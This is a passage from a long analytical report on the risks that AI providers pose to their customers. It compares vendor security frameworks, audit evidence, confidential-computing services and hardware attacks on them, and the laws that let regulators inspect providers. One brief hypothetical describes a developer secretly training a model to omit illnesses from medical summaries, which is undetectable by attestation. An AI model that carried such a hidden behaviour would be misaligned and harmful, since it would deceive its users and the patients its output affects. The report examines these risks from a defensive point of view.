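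Google is also the only one of the four to mention insiders at the company that makes the model. Google includes them under "Data Poisoning", "Model Source Tampering" and "Model Exfiltration", and in the last it distinguishes them from outsiders who have taken over an insider's account.

All of these entries are about models and training data, which is not what intruders took from Microsoft and Fireworks. Google has no entry for a provider's signing keys, the passwords customers leave with a host, or customers' files that the host can open. Notion's stolen chats fit Google's list slightly better. "Excessive Data Handling" covers keeping user data longer than the rules allow, which Notion says happened at Fireworks. "Sensitive Data Disclosure" mentions that weaknesses in storage can leak stored prompts, but Google defines this risk as disclosure through querying the model, and copying a file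 of transcripts doesn't involve a query.

CoSAI has developed Google's list further. In September 2025 Google donated the data behind SAIF to the coalition, including a new version of its map of AI risks, according to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). The coalition's list of controls now includes "Model and Data Execution Integrity", under which hosts should limit changes to a running AI system and keep a permanent record of them. This control would apply directly to the edits at xAI.

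The map leaves out individual supply chain threats. CoSAI explains that they can affect nearly every stage of an AI system and would clutter the diagram, and it lists adding them as a possible next step. The omission is reasonable for a diagram, but an AI provider is part of its customer's supply chain, so the map leaves out the kind of threat that matters to a customer worried about its provider.

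Microsoft's guide mentions the need to safeguard the infrastructure, training data and weights. But its security advice for that layer is about filtering harmful prompts and answers, which doesn't help against an intruder who is already inside. In AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, the closest advice is to evaluate the risks from third-party providers.

None of the four treats concentration as a risk. CoSAI lists "vendor lock-in for business processes" and dependence on the provider's safety systems as drawbacks of finished AI products. But lock-in is a problem for one customer that wants to leave, even if the provider has no others. Google's "Denial of ML Service" covers only attackers who exhaust a model with too many or too demanding queries, so it would exclude AWS's empty directory entry and the government order against Fable 5.

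| Question | Google | CoSAI | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise of the provider? | In part: "Model Source Tampering", "Model Exfiltration", "Model Deployment Tampering" | In part, as duties of "AI Model Serving" and "AI Platform Provider" | In part, under "AI platform" | In part, under "Risk management" |
| Insiders at the provider? | Yes, in "Data Poisoning", "Model Source Tampering" and "Model Exfiltration" | No | No | No |
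| Concentration? | No | Only "Vendor lock-in for business processes" | No | No |
| Who must act? | Whoever trains the model, and customers that store one | One accountable party per component | Whoever performs the task | Mainly the customer |
| What evidence does the customer get? | None | Audit reports, test summaries, model documentation | None | None beyond terms and contracts |
| What if the provider fails? | General incident response | Agreed procedures, with remedies left to contracts | General advice to respond and recover | Timeouts, retries and other AWS regions, under "Resilience" |

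### Dangers the customer can't do anything about

A partial entry can look more useful than it is. Google marks each risk as one that can be reduced by "model creators", who train models, "model consumers", who build applications on them, or both. It lists both for "Model Exfiltration" and "Model Deployment Tampering", so the insurer would expect to find something it could do about them.

In Google's *Controls*, every specific control against these two risks applies to consumers only "if storing models", so none apply to the insurer, which stores no models. The insurer still has general duties, such as planning for incidents, but Google offers it no way to check whether the company that stores the model has limited access to it.

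The two roles also leave no clear place for a company like Fireworks, which did not train the models it hosts for customers that build applications. CoSAI corrected this in its framework by treating the model's developer, the company that serves the model, and the underlying platform as separate roles. The framework requires the company that serves the model to check that the model is intact when it loads and while it runs, and to run it on machines that are isolated or that shield their memory.

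Google makes the opposite mistake with "Denial of ML Service", a risk it assigns only to consumers. It describes attackers flooding a shared model's interface until nobody else can use it. Only the provider can limit everyone's traffic to the model, because a consumer controls only the traffic to its own application.

The questions in Google's *Risk Self Assessment* are also about the reader's own systems. Google asks, for instance, whether "you" have a complete inventory of models and strong controls on who can read or copy them. These are good questions, and a customer could learn more by sending them to its provider.

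### What to do when the provider fails

AWS gives the most specific advice on outages. It sorts customers into five scopes by how much of the AI system they own. An employee using a public chatbot is in Scope 1, and a company using business software with built-in AI is in Scope 2. The insurer is in Scope 3 because it builds its own application on someone else's model. Scope 4 is for customers that fine-tune a model, and Scope 5 is for those that train their own.

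For Scopes 1 and 2, AWS tells customers to examine the provider's risks and how it manages them. It also tells them to consider how their business would be affected if the model or its interface became unavailable. From Scope 3 upwards, the risk advice is mainly about malicious prompts, and AWS recommends its own filter, Bedrock Guardrails. To keep the application running, AWS suggests timeouts, retries and "circuit breakers", which stop an application from continuing to call a service that has failed. It advises customers that want to use a second AWS region to check that the region offers the same features.

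This change of subject is odd because a Scope 3 customer still has a provider, which may well be AWS. AWS's example of Scope 3 is a chatbot that uses Claude through Bedrock. A customer that followed the matrix closely would investigate the maker of its scheduling software but not the company that runs its model.

A second region would have helped some customers during the AWS failure of October 2025, but not during the suspension of Fable 5. AWS does tell Scope 3 customers to read the legal terms of both the service and the model, and they might learn from these how quickly either company can withdraw. It also refers readers to its general guides on reliability, so its advice on outages extends beyond the matrix.

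CoSAI wants customers to settle procedures with their vendors in advance. It proposes 30 days to list all AI systems, vendors and unclear duties, then 90 days to put the division of duties into contracts and rehearse an incident with the vendors. It also says platforms should guarantee uptime and notify customers of incidents. It doesn't define any consequences for a vendor that fails to do so, leaving penalties and remedies to the law and the customer's contracts.

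This plan assumes that the vendor is willing to negotiate. A large bank might get Microsoft to sign its table of duties, but a company with 20 employees will get the standard terms. The small company would benefit more from listing every key and file its provider can reach, and practising replacing all the keys within a day. It can do both alone, though none of the four guides recommends either. Customers of the platforms that intruders broke into in autumn 2026 needed both the list and the practice.

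### What a SOC 2 report or ISO certificate shows

Vendors' statements about their own security are usually brief. Google Cloud tells customers that its foundation models have "extensive access controls" and advanced monitoring. Microsoft says it is responsible for delivering secure and trustworthy AI infrastructure. Customers can't test either statement, though both may be true.

CoSAI is the only one of the four to list the evidence that customers should ask for. A cloud platform should supply a SOC 2 Type II report, a summary of a penetration test (an attempted break-in by hired specialists), and its promised response times for incidents. A model provider should supply documents on the model and its training data, the results of tests for bias and misuse, and a list of software components. The model provider list doesn't cover who can copy the weights or edit a prompt. Customers of a company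 that both develops and hosts its models should therefore ask for both sets of evidence.

For the most independent AI agents, CoSAI also asks for results from emergency stop tests, run monthly or after each new deployment. These results are stronger evidence than a policy document because they show that the agent stopped when someone triggered the stop. CoSAI doesn't ask for similar evidence about a provider's keys, such as a record of when the provider last replaced one in an exercise.

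For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months, and lists the tests and any failures. The insurer might learn, for example, that the auditor checked the records of 25 departing employees and found that the provider had promptly cancelled the logins of 24, which is much better evidence than the provider's own promise.

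ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company identifies its risks, chooses controls for them and regularly reviews the result. Certificates last three years, with smaller audits in between. The certificate lists which parts of the company it covers but includes no test results. It gives customers weaker evidence than a full SOC 2 Type II report, but it shows that someone at the provider is responsible for considering these risks.

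The provider decides which of its systems either document covers. A report on an identity system for companies could list no problems while a separate consumer system still accepts a key from 2016. The SOC 2 auditor also tests the controls the provider has described. If the provider's rules let staff change keys by hand without a deadline, the auditor might not report an indefinite pause in key changes as a failure.

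Under the "carve-out" method, a SOC 2 report names a supplier, but the auditor does not test the supplier's own controls. The report may also exclude development machines. The second intrusion at Fireworks reached its development machines through a cloud supplier, so customers could have read a clean report on the main service and learned nothing about that route.

The review board's criticism of FedRAMP, the US government's vetting programme, applies here too, because an audit is limited by what the auditor has to check.

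SOC 2 is more useful against insiders. Auditors normally check that software changes have a recorded approval, and often that someone other than the author approved them. If a provider treats its system prompts as software, the report will contain some evidence about whether one employee can change them alone, but the auditor may never look at prompts that are treated as ordinary text. Customers can ask the provider how it treats them.

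Neither document measures concentration. An auditor can examine one provider's backup plans but doesn't know how many of the insurer's other suppliers depend on that provider.

Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026), an opinion piece, proposes requiring model companies to produce an equivalent of a SOC 2 Type II report that covers the model's behaviour, the handling of training data, and the response to vulnerabilities. This would be an improvement, because auditors designed the ordinary report for computer systems in general and not for the behaviour of language models. But it would do little about thefts like those at Microsoft and Fireworks. The ordinary report already covers keys and logins, and better evidence on them would require a wider scope and stricter tests.

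### Whether other guides do better

If vendors alone left out these dangers, their motives would look suspicious. Two catalogues that no single vendor wrote are more complete.

The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit, but its members include cloud vendors. The current version of its AI Controls Matrix, 1.1, distributes 247 control objectives among five roles, including the cloud provider, model provider and AI customer, according to the alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). The alliance built the matrix on its older catalogue for cloud services, which already covered key rotation and background checks on staff.

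The US standards institute NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular use. The catalogue includes insider-threat programmes, continuous monitoring of outside service providers, and the use of diverse suppliers. Supplier diversity is the closest any of these guides comes to a control on concentration, but it protects the organisation that uses it, not everyone else who shares its supplier.

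These catalogues are far longer than the vendors' guides, so they naturally contain more, but they share the guides' main weakness. Even if a catalogue makes a provider responsible for rotating its keys, the customer still needs separate evidence that the provider does so.

In a working draft on AI security policy, the independent writer ekr (2026) states more bluntly than any of the four vendors that "using AI models requires trusting the model provider". Customers who send data to a hosted model have to trust the provider not to misuse the data and to return appropriate answers. ekr considers models that customers run themselves somewhat safer, but warns that these can also behave maliciously if an untrustworthy company trained them. None of the four vendors puts the same warning at the top of its guide, though it would take only two sentences.

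### Why the vendor is mostly missing

Commercial interest is the obvious explanation. A vendor gains little by telling customers that it might lose their data, but it can sell them tools for their share of the security work. AWS recommends Bedrock Guardrails, and Microsoft suggests Azure AI Content Safety. In *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, Curry and Chuvakin (2025), two Google security consultants, introduce a paper that translates each SAIF control into steps a customer can take in Google Cloud. The best evidence for this explanation is in AWS's matrix, where the advice to examine the provider stops once the provider is likely to be AWS.

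Google's guide mentions the danger of disloyal employees in three separate entries, which is evidence that the company is not trying to hide it. But this danger is easy to admit, because in those entries the insider steals or damages a model, and much of the harm falls on the company that made it. The guide does not mention an employee who reads a customer's prompts, a risk that would be more awkward to discuss with potential customers.

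The vendors can also argue that they chose a narrower subject. AWS begins its matrix by noting that established security practices still matter and that AI brings additional concerns. A stolen signing key is an old problem, and an AI security guide that repeated every old problem would be as long as NIST's catalogue. Microsoft's page is meant to divide up tasks, not to list threats. This argument explains most of the omissions well, including the omission of signing keys, but it doesn't explain why concentration is missing, since having so many applications run on so few models is at least partly a new problem.

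The vendors may leave some of these matters to audit reports and contracts, since a SOC 2 report can cover staff access, approval of changes and the handling of keys. In that case, a guide should tell its readers where to look. CoSAI does this, but Microsoft's guide refers readers to several outside lists of attacks on AI and not to an audit report on Microsoft.

Most of the gaps probably exist because the frameworks deliberately cover a narrow subject, but commercial interest may explain why the ones that are easy to fix remain. AWS could extend its question about providers to Scope 3 by adding one line, and Microsoft could direct readers to its audit reports by adding one link. The evidence for a commercial motive is circumstantial, though, and someone who never thought of the vendor as a threat would have written much the same guides.

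CoSAI does much of its work on GitHub, so a researcher could test these explanations by checking whether anyone has proposed an entry on compromise of the provider and, if so, why the group turned it down. If vendors left out stored customer keys because they had not thought of them, the next editions should add an entry in response to the break-ins at fourteen platforms in autumn 2026. If those editions add new attacks on customers' applications but still leave out stored customer keys, a commercial motive becomes more likely. A comparison with guides from security companies that don't host models would also help, although those companies have their own products to sell and may exaggerate the danger.

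Customers can test the third explanation themselves. Providers usually share their full SOC 2 report with a customer that signs a confidentiality agreement. The insurer could check the report for the systems that hold the signing keys, the approval of changes to system prompts, and the suppliers whose machines the provider rents. If it finds test results for all of these, their omission from the guides matters much less. If the provider left any of them out of the audit, the insurer can at least ask why before it sends the next medical report.

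## Limiting what a compromised provider can see

A few companies have built AI services that are meant to stop even their own staff from reading what users send. If this works, an intruder with a stolen staff login cannot read it either. The best documented example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which since 2024 has handled requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac.

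Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why the company did not simply promise to keep no records. A provider can break such a promise by accident, for instance when an update adds a log or an engineer records traffic while looking for a fault, and nobody outside can tell. Fireworks had promised Notion by contract to keep no records, but intruders still found Notion users' chats.

Homomorphic encryption could in theory let a provider run a model on encrypted text without decrypting it, but the security company Trail of Bits notes in *PCC* (2024) that this doesn't yet work at the scale of large language models. The machine that runs the model therefore has to process the prompt in plain text, and Apple's design is meant to keep everyone else from seeing it.

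### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

**Hardware root of trust.** Each of Apple's original Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers contains a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that holds secret keys and never releases them. Apple takes high-resolution images of the server's components at the factory, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys, and users' devices send nothing to a server without one.

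**Measured software.** The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and it records a hash of that code, called a measurement. Nobody can load more code while the server is running. Apple left out general-purpose logging and the remote login tools that administrators normally use. Its staff receive only a fixed set of statistics and error reports.

**Attestation.** The server gives the user's device an attestation, which is signed evidence of the server's measurements. The device can use it to confirm that the server is certified and to identify the software the server is running.

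A user's device sends data to an Apple Private Cloud Compute server only if the measurements of the server's software match a release in a public log. Apple cannot remove an entry from this log without detection. Apple also publishes the software, but allows up to 90 days for this after a release enters the log, so devices may trust a release for weeks before any outsider has examined it. The log can't prevent a harmful release, but it would leave permanent public evidence of one.

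**Encryption to attested machines only.** If the measurements match, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. The equipment that distributes requests among the servers never holds the key, whereas the gateways that many business customers use do. The request does not include the user's name, and a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. An intruder who controlled one server would get a small share of the traffic and could not pick out a particular person's requests.

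The server deletes each request after answering it. It also encrypts its disk with a random key and discards that key at every restart, so any data left there by mistake becomes unreadable.

Outsiders can test much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for inspecting the software, as well as source code for some of its most important parts. Apple pays between $50,000 and $1 million for serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek. Trail of Bits called the design exceptional.

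Such a service would lack much of what intruders took in the earlier cases, because it would have no archive of chats to copy and no staff login that opens users' text. But the key Apple uses to certify its servers is still a master secret. Someone who stole it could presumably certify their own machine and make it appear to run approved software, though they would also have to get devices to send requests there. Apple also keeps a great deal of power, because it designs the chips, certifies the servers and writes the software that does the checking.

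### Who else offers this

In November 2025 Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Google promises in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) that users' data is not available to anyone else, "including Google".

NCC Group, a security company that Google hired to review the system, is more cautious. In its report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could still access the data. A central Google system called Borg Prime checks each server's attestation and issues a signed token that the other servers accept. If Borg Prime issued a fraudulent token to an altered server, that server could send copies of users' data elsewhere.

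Borg Prime is therefore the closest parallel here to Microsoft's stolen signing key. Anderson and colleagues write that Google's procedures prevent any single insider from misusing Borg Prime, and that they know of no commercially reasonable protection Google has left out. They did not examine the AMD-based platform that runs part of the service. At launch, outsiders could also see less of Google's system than they can of Apple's. Google published digests of the server software but had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestations, though it planned to.

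InfoQ (2025) names Meta's Private Processing as a third service with similar aims. According to statements collected by sysdesign-wiki, Meta has said that users' devices check its software against a ledger kept by a third party, and that it will release the software to researchers.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. NVIDIA says its chips are already in use there, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the full protections would be phased in during a preview in summer 2026. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Patil and Lagar-Cavilla of Google say the two companies built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

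The Apple and Google services handle requests from people's own devices, so they don't help the insurer that rents Claude through Foundry. Businesses can buy attested inference from small specialists such as Tinfoil, which records its code measurements in a public log, and Prem, whose users can check the attestation in their browser. They can also rent protected machines from a large cloud company and run an open model on them, which gives them more control but means they have to maintain the system themselves.

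Developers of the most capable models may also be reluctant to give up the ability to read customers' prompts. The human review that Anthropic required for Claude Fable 5, for example, is impossible if the operator cannot read them. Google partly avoids this conflict by running automatic safety filters inside the protected system. That may be enough for everyday requests, but investigating a suspected hacker usually requires a person to read the hacker's prompts.

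### What the protection costs in speed

Services outside Apple's own servers mostly rely on features of ordinary data centre chips. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a virtual machine so that the host's administrators cannot read it. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. The encryption takes time, and measurements of the delay differ widely:

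| Study | Nvidia chip | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | About 15% for a small model and 17% for a larger one |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | 1–3% with well-adjusted software, 30–40% with standard software |

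Asad and Grunseid explain why the software matters so much. With the protection on, each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because it had to pass through an encrypted channel. A synthetic test that sent about 181 commands to produce each piece of text took 2.4 times as long as without protection, but only 4% longer when they bundled the commands into one. Training a model on eight chips was 10–13% slower, mainly because the chips have to encrypt what they send each other.

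Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they benefit from reporting a low figure. But they tested the same machine with the protection on and off, and they published the unfavorable results too. Their figure of 1–3% is plausible for a specialist who has adjusted the software.

Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla's Anonym, used a machine type that anyone can rent from Google Cloud, so their results are probably closer to what an ordinary customer would get at first. Users waited 22–28% longer for the first word of an answer. A provider would need about 18–21% more machines to serve the same traffic, and Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 15–25% extra capacity. The delay and extra machines seem acceptable for medical reports, but a company that uses a model to sort public web pages would gain little in return for them.

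### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections. Some attacks require physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published one called TEE.fail. It uses a small device attached to a computer's memory to capture secret keys. The device costs about $1,000, according to Unmitigated Risk. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also control the operating system.

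SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys can include those that sign attestations for Intel's and AMD's protected machines. An attacker could then defeat Nvidia's protection too and run an AI model with no safeguards, while customers still received valid attestations. Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither plans to fix the problem, according to SC Media.

Other attacks need only control of the host's software. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which gives a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of AMD-protected machines. The attack also lets the host forge those machines' attestations, according to Tom's Hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors.

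AMD has fixed some flaws of this kind, though customers may wait months for the fixes. *StackWarp* (2026), from the German research centre CISPA, describes an attack that affects five generations of AMD processors. AMD rated it as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server chips had been available since July 2025, six months before the announcement. Two further attacks, Mior and Skyfall, need control of the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among its tenants. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD released its first fixes on 12 August, but that server makers would not get the remaining firmware until November and December.

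Manufacturers also exclude some attacks from what they promise to prevent. TDXRay showed, in tests on Intel's system, that a host can follow a protected machine's patterns of memory use without reading the memory itself. AMD responded, in a document also titled *TDXRay*, that such techniques are already known and outside the protection its own system offers. AMD advises programmers to write code that does not reveal secrets in this way.

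An intruder who has broken deep into a provider or its cloud supplier has "control of the host", and customers buy this protection to withstand such an intruder. AMD's low rating for StackWarp should therefore not reassure them much. The need for physical access is more reassuring, since Storm-0558 and the thieves at Fireworks worked remotely, but some data centre employees have that access.

A copied attestation key is dangerous for the same reason as Microsoft's signing key. If customers accept any genuine processor, they will also accept a machine anywhere that uses a key copied from one. Apple addresses this for its servers at Google with a public ledger of the hardware that belongs to the service. For components that could leak users' data, Apple also requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen key should not be enough to get a machine accepted.

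These attacks make the protection weaker than its sellers suggest, but it still helps. An intruder at Fireworks needed only a working login to read customers' secrets. Against a well-run protected service, the same intruder would also have needed an unpatched flaw and the skill to exploit it. A state-backed group might manage that, but most criminals would probably look for an easier target.

### What attestation cannot prove

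Attestation shows which software is running. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that this software may still contain flaws or backdoors. For example, a chat service could truthfully attest that it runs a program that sends every conversation to an advertiser. Attestation therefore needs a public log and people who read the published code.

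Reading the code does not help much in checking the model itself, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by inspecting billions of weights. If a developer had trained a model to leave earlier illnesses out of medical summaries, every server would still correctly attest that it was running that model. The attestation, like the signature on a downloaded model file, identifies the model but is not evidence of its quality.

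Attestation can reveal a secret change if the measurements cover everything that affects the answers. If xAI had included Grok's system prompt in the measured software, an edit to the prompt would have produced a new measurement, and customers' applications could have refused the new version until somebody approved it. If the server had loaded the prompt separately as ordinary text, the edit would not have changed the measurement. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes attesting to a model's properties as well as its identity, but a customer would still have to decide which properties make a model trustworthy.

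Attestation doesn't keep a service running, because whoever controls a machine can switch it off. It can even cause an outage if staff install an urgent repair before adding it to the log, because customers' software that checks the log will refuse to connect. Anderson and colleagues also found ways to overload parts of Google's service, though they rated the risk low.

### Simpler measures

Customers whose provider offers no attested service can still reduce what an intruder would find.

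A customer can restrict a key to one storage area, one model, a daily spending limit or requests from known internet addresses, and can also make it expire. In both thefts of model keys that Wiz traced, a key that lasted a day would have expired before the heavy use began. But an intruder who is still inside the provider can steal the replacement, and these restrictions don't stop someone who holds the provider's own signing key.

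**Customer-held encryption keys.** Many cloud services let a customer control the key that encrypts its stored files. A thief who copies the files or a backup then can't read them. But the service has to decrypt the files to work with them, and will do so for anyone who appears to be the customer. Storm-0558 read email through Microsoft's mail service, so it would probably have received decrypted messages even if the State Department had held the encryption key.

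Customer-held keys give much better protection when combined with attestation. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes checking a machine's state before giving it access to protected resources. An insurer could keep its key outside the provider's systems and release it only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. But if the insurer's key system fails, the application stops too.

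A provider with **zero data retention** stores no prompts for an intruder to steal, but the intruder can still read requests as they arrive. Customers should ask whether the zero-retention promise covers logs, crash reports, development machines and optional features such as Notion's Insights.

**Removing secrets from prompts.** The insurer's application can replace a patient's name with "Patient A" before it sends a report and restore the name in the summary. The provider never receives the name, so this helps however the provider fails. It works best for passwords and API keys, which software can often recognise by their format. A medical history is harder to disguise, since a rare illness and a small town may identify the patient even without a name.

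The filtering software will also miss some secrets. If 10,000 prompts each contain a password and the software finds 99% of them, 100 passwords still reach the provider. That may be enough for a determined thief, as it was in the attack on Cursor's users. Filtering therefore works best alongside short-lived keys, because any it misses soon stop working.

**Logs the customer owns.** The insurer can record when its application called a model, which version it asked for and how much text it sent. If the provider's bill shows far more use than this record, someone else may be using the insurer's key. The insurer can also send the same test questions every day and compare the answers, which might reveal a change to the model. But its log won't show an intruder who gets into the provider's systems directly. To detect that, the insurer needs the provider's access records, like the premium log that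 exposed the 2023 breach, and should copy them to storage it controls. A log that contains full prompts would be worth stealing, so it is safer to store only hashes and totals unless the insurer needs the text.

| Measure | Stolen identity key | Theft of stored data | Secret change of the model | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference without storage | An intruder can pose as a customer but finds no past requests | Strong protection | Reveals it if measurements cover weights and prompts | No help, and a failed check stops the service |
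| Narrow, short-lived keys | No help against forged tokens | Limits what stolen keys open | No help | No help, and a missed renewal stops the application |
| Customer-held encryption keys | Little help, unless only attested machines can get the key | Protects copied files | No help | No help, and losing the key means losing the data |
| Zero data retention | Leaves less to read | Strong protection if the provider complies | No help | No help |
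| Removing secrets from prompts | Leaves less to read | Leaves less to steal | No help | No help |
| Customer-owned logs | May reveal it if they include the provider's access records | Help to establish what was taken | Regular tests may reveal it | Show when it began, but do not restore service |

The insurer still needs a backup host in case of outages, and if that host receives real medical reports, it needs the same protection as the first. Removing names and passwords is a good first step because the insurer can do it without the provider's cooperation and use the same filter for both hosts.

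## Who can inspect an AI provider

An insurer can remove names from the prompts it sends to its AI provider, but it can't require the provider to show how it stores its signing keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked Microsoft such questions after the 2023 breach and published much of what it learned, but the board has since lost its members. When AI agents break into other companies' systems, the AI companies now largely control the investigation and what the public learns about it, as Johnson reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026).

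### What became of the review board

President Joe Biden created the board by executive order in 2021. The idea came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, which are binding orders to testify or hand over documents, but the review board could only ask. The Department of Homeland Security requested subpoena power for the board, and Biden wanted Congress to make the board permanent, according to *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the record of a January 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Congress did neither, so the next administration could remove all the board's members with just a memo.

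On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the department's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, issued the memo ending all current memberships of its advisory committees. The Hacker News' *DHS Advisory Committee Memberships* (2025) quotes his reason, a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked intrusion into telecommunications networks.

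The Record wrote that the department removed all the board's members, while Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) mentioned only those from outside government. On either account, the board lost its outside experts. In March 2025 the department gave notice that it was ending its discretionary advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. Lawmakers introduced bills in late 2026 to create new boards, which suggests they don't expect the old one to return.

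The loss would matter less if another authority could do the same work. Several laws now let regulators inspect parts of an AI provider, and the European laws grant the broadest powers.

### What European authorities may see

Financial supervisors have the strongest powers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate the technology suppliers the sector depends on most. One of the three then oversees each supplier and may demand documents, question staff and inspect its premises. A supplier that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

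The overseer can only recommend repairs, but national supervisors tell financial firms about the risks it finds. As a last resort, the supervisors can make those firms stop using the service. No other law discussed here comes as close to doing what the review board did for Microsoft's customers, and unlike the board, the overseer doesn't depend on the company's voluntary cooperation.

The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. A European insurer that uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry would therefore benefit from regulators' supervision of Microsoft, but not of Anthropic, which operates the service.

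DORA also gives the insurer its own right to inspect a supplier, directly or through an auditor it appoints. The contract must include this right if the technology service supports a critical or important function, whether the supplier is a small model host or a large cloud provider. DORA does not give a hospital this right. Few insurers have staff who could examine a signing system, so the right is probably most useful to those that share an auditor.

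NIS2, a broader EU law on cybersecurity, covers cloud companies regardless of who their customers are, and a company that rents out hosted models will often count as a cloud company. National authorities can inspect such a company and order security audits. After a significant incident, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, and must tell its customers where appropriate. EU countries had until October 2024 to write these rules into national law.

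The EU AI Act's security requirements are limited. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must protect the model and the machines that hold it, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

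The details are in a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Developers who follow its safety and security chapter state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, and protect model weights from theft. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days. This would cover stolen weights but not Notion's chats or Cursor's storage key, which were neither weights nor a danger arising from a model. The reports go to the AI Office, not to customers, who may at most see a summary of the developer's safety plans.

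### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most powerful ones) to publish a safety framework if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary, so customers won't learn from it whether their own provider had an incident.

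New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to assess large developers. The office could become a real inspector if it hires security specialists, though the act focuses on catastrophic harm from models.

Older kinds of law apply more widely. California's breach law requires a company that holds personal data it doesn't own to tell the owner immediately after discovering that someone has probably taken it. This covers a host such as Fireworks. But the law defines personal information as a list of items such as licence numbers, medical information and passwords, which would leave out many private chats. California's privacy regulator will also require yearly cybersecurity audits of many companies that handle large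 amounts of personal data. The biggest must finish their first audit by April 2028. The auditor may be an employee if they are independent of the work they check, and customers have no right to see the result.

| Law | Who inspects | What customers learn | Start | Covers a host that trains no frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial supervisors; financial firms under their contracts | Financial firms learn of the risks found | January 2025 | Yes, if it serves financial firms |
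| NIS2 | National authorities | Incident warnings, where appropriate | October 2024, later in some countries | Usually, as a cloud service |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | Summaries at most | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | Usually not |
| California's SB 53 | No regular inspector | Published frameworks, anonymised summaries | January 2026 | No |
| California's audit rules | Independent auditors, who may be employees | Nothing | First reports by April 2028 | Yes, if it handles enough personal data |
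| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office | Published safety plans | January 2027 | No |

Legislators wrote AI laws with dangerous models in mind, so the laws mostly apply to companies that train very large models. Fireworks and most of the other platforms that lost customers' keys in autumn 2026 don't train models that large. Laws that don't mention AI are more useful to a customer worried about stolen data.

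### What companies have only promised

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds carry much of the traffic to hosted models, did not sign.

Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. An evaluator who works inside a company for months could learn far more than a visitor who tests one model. But Johnson notes that AI companies control the scope, terms and timing of the access they already give to groups such as METR. The pledges improve on this only if the evaluators can choose what to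 examine and publish their findings without permission. Evaluators who specialise in how models behave may also have no reason to look at key storage or staff logins.

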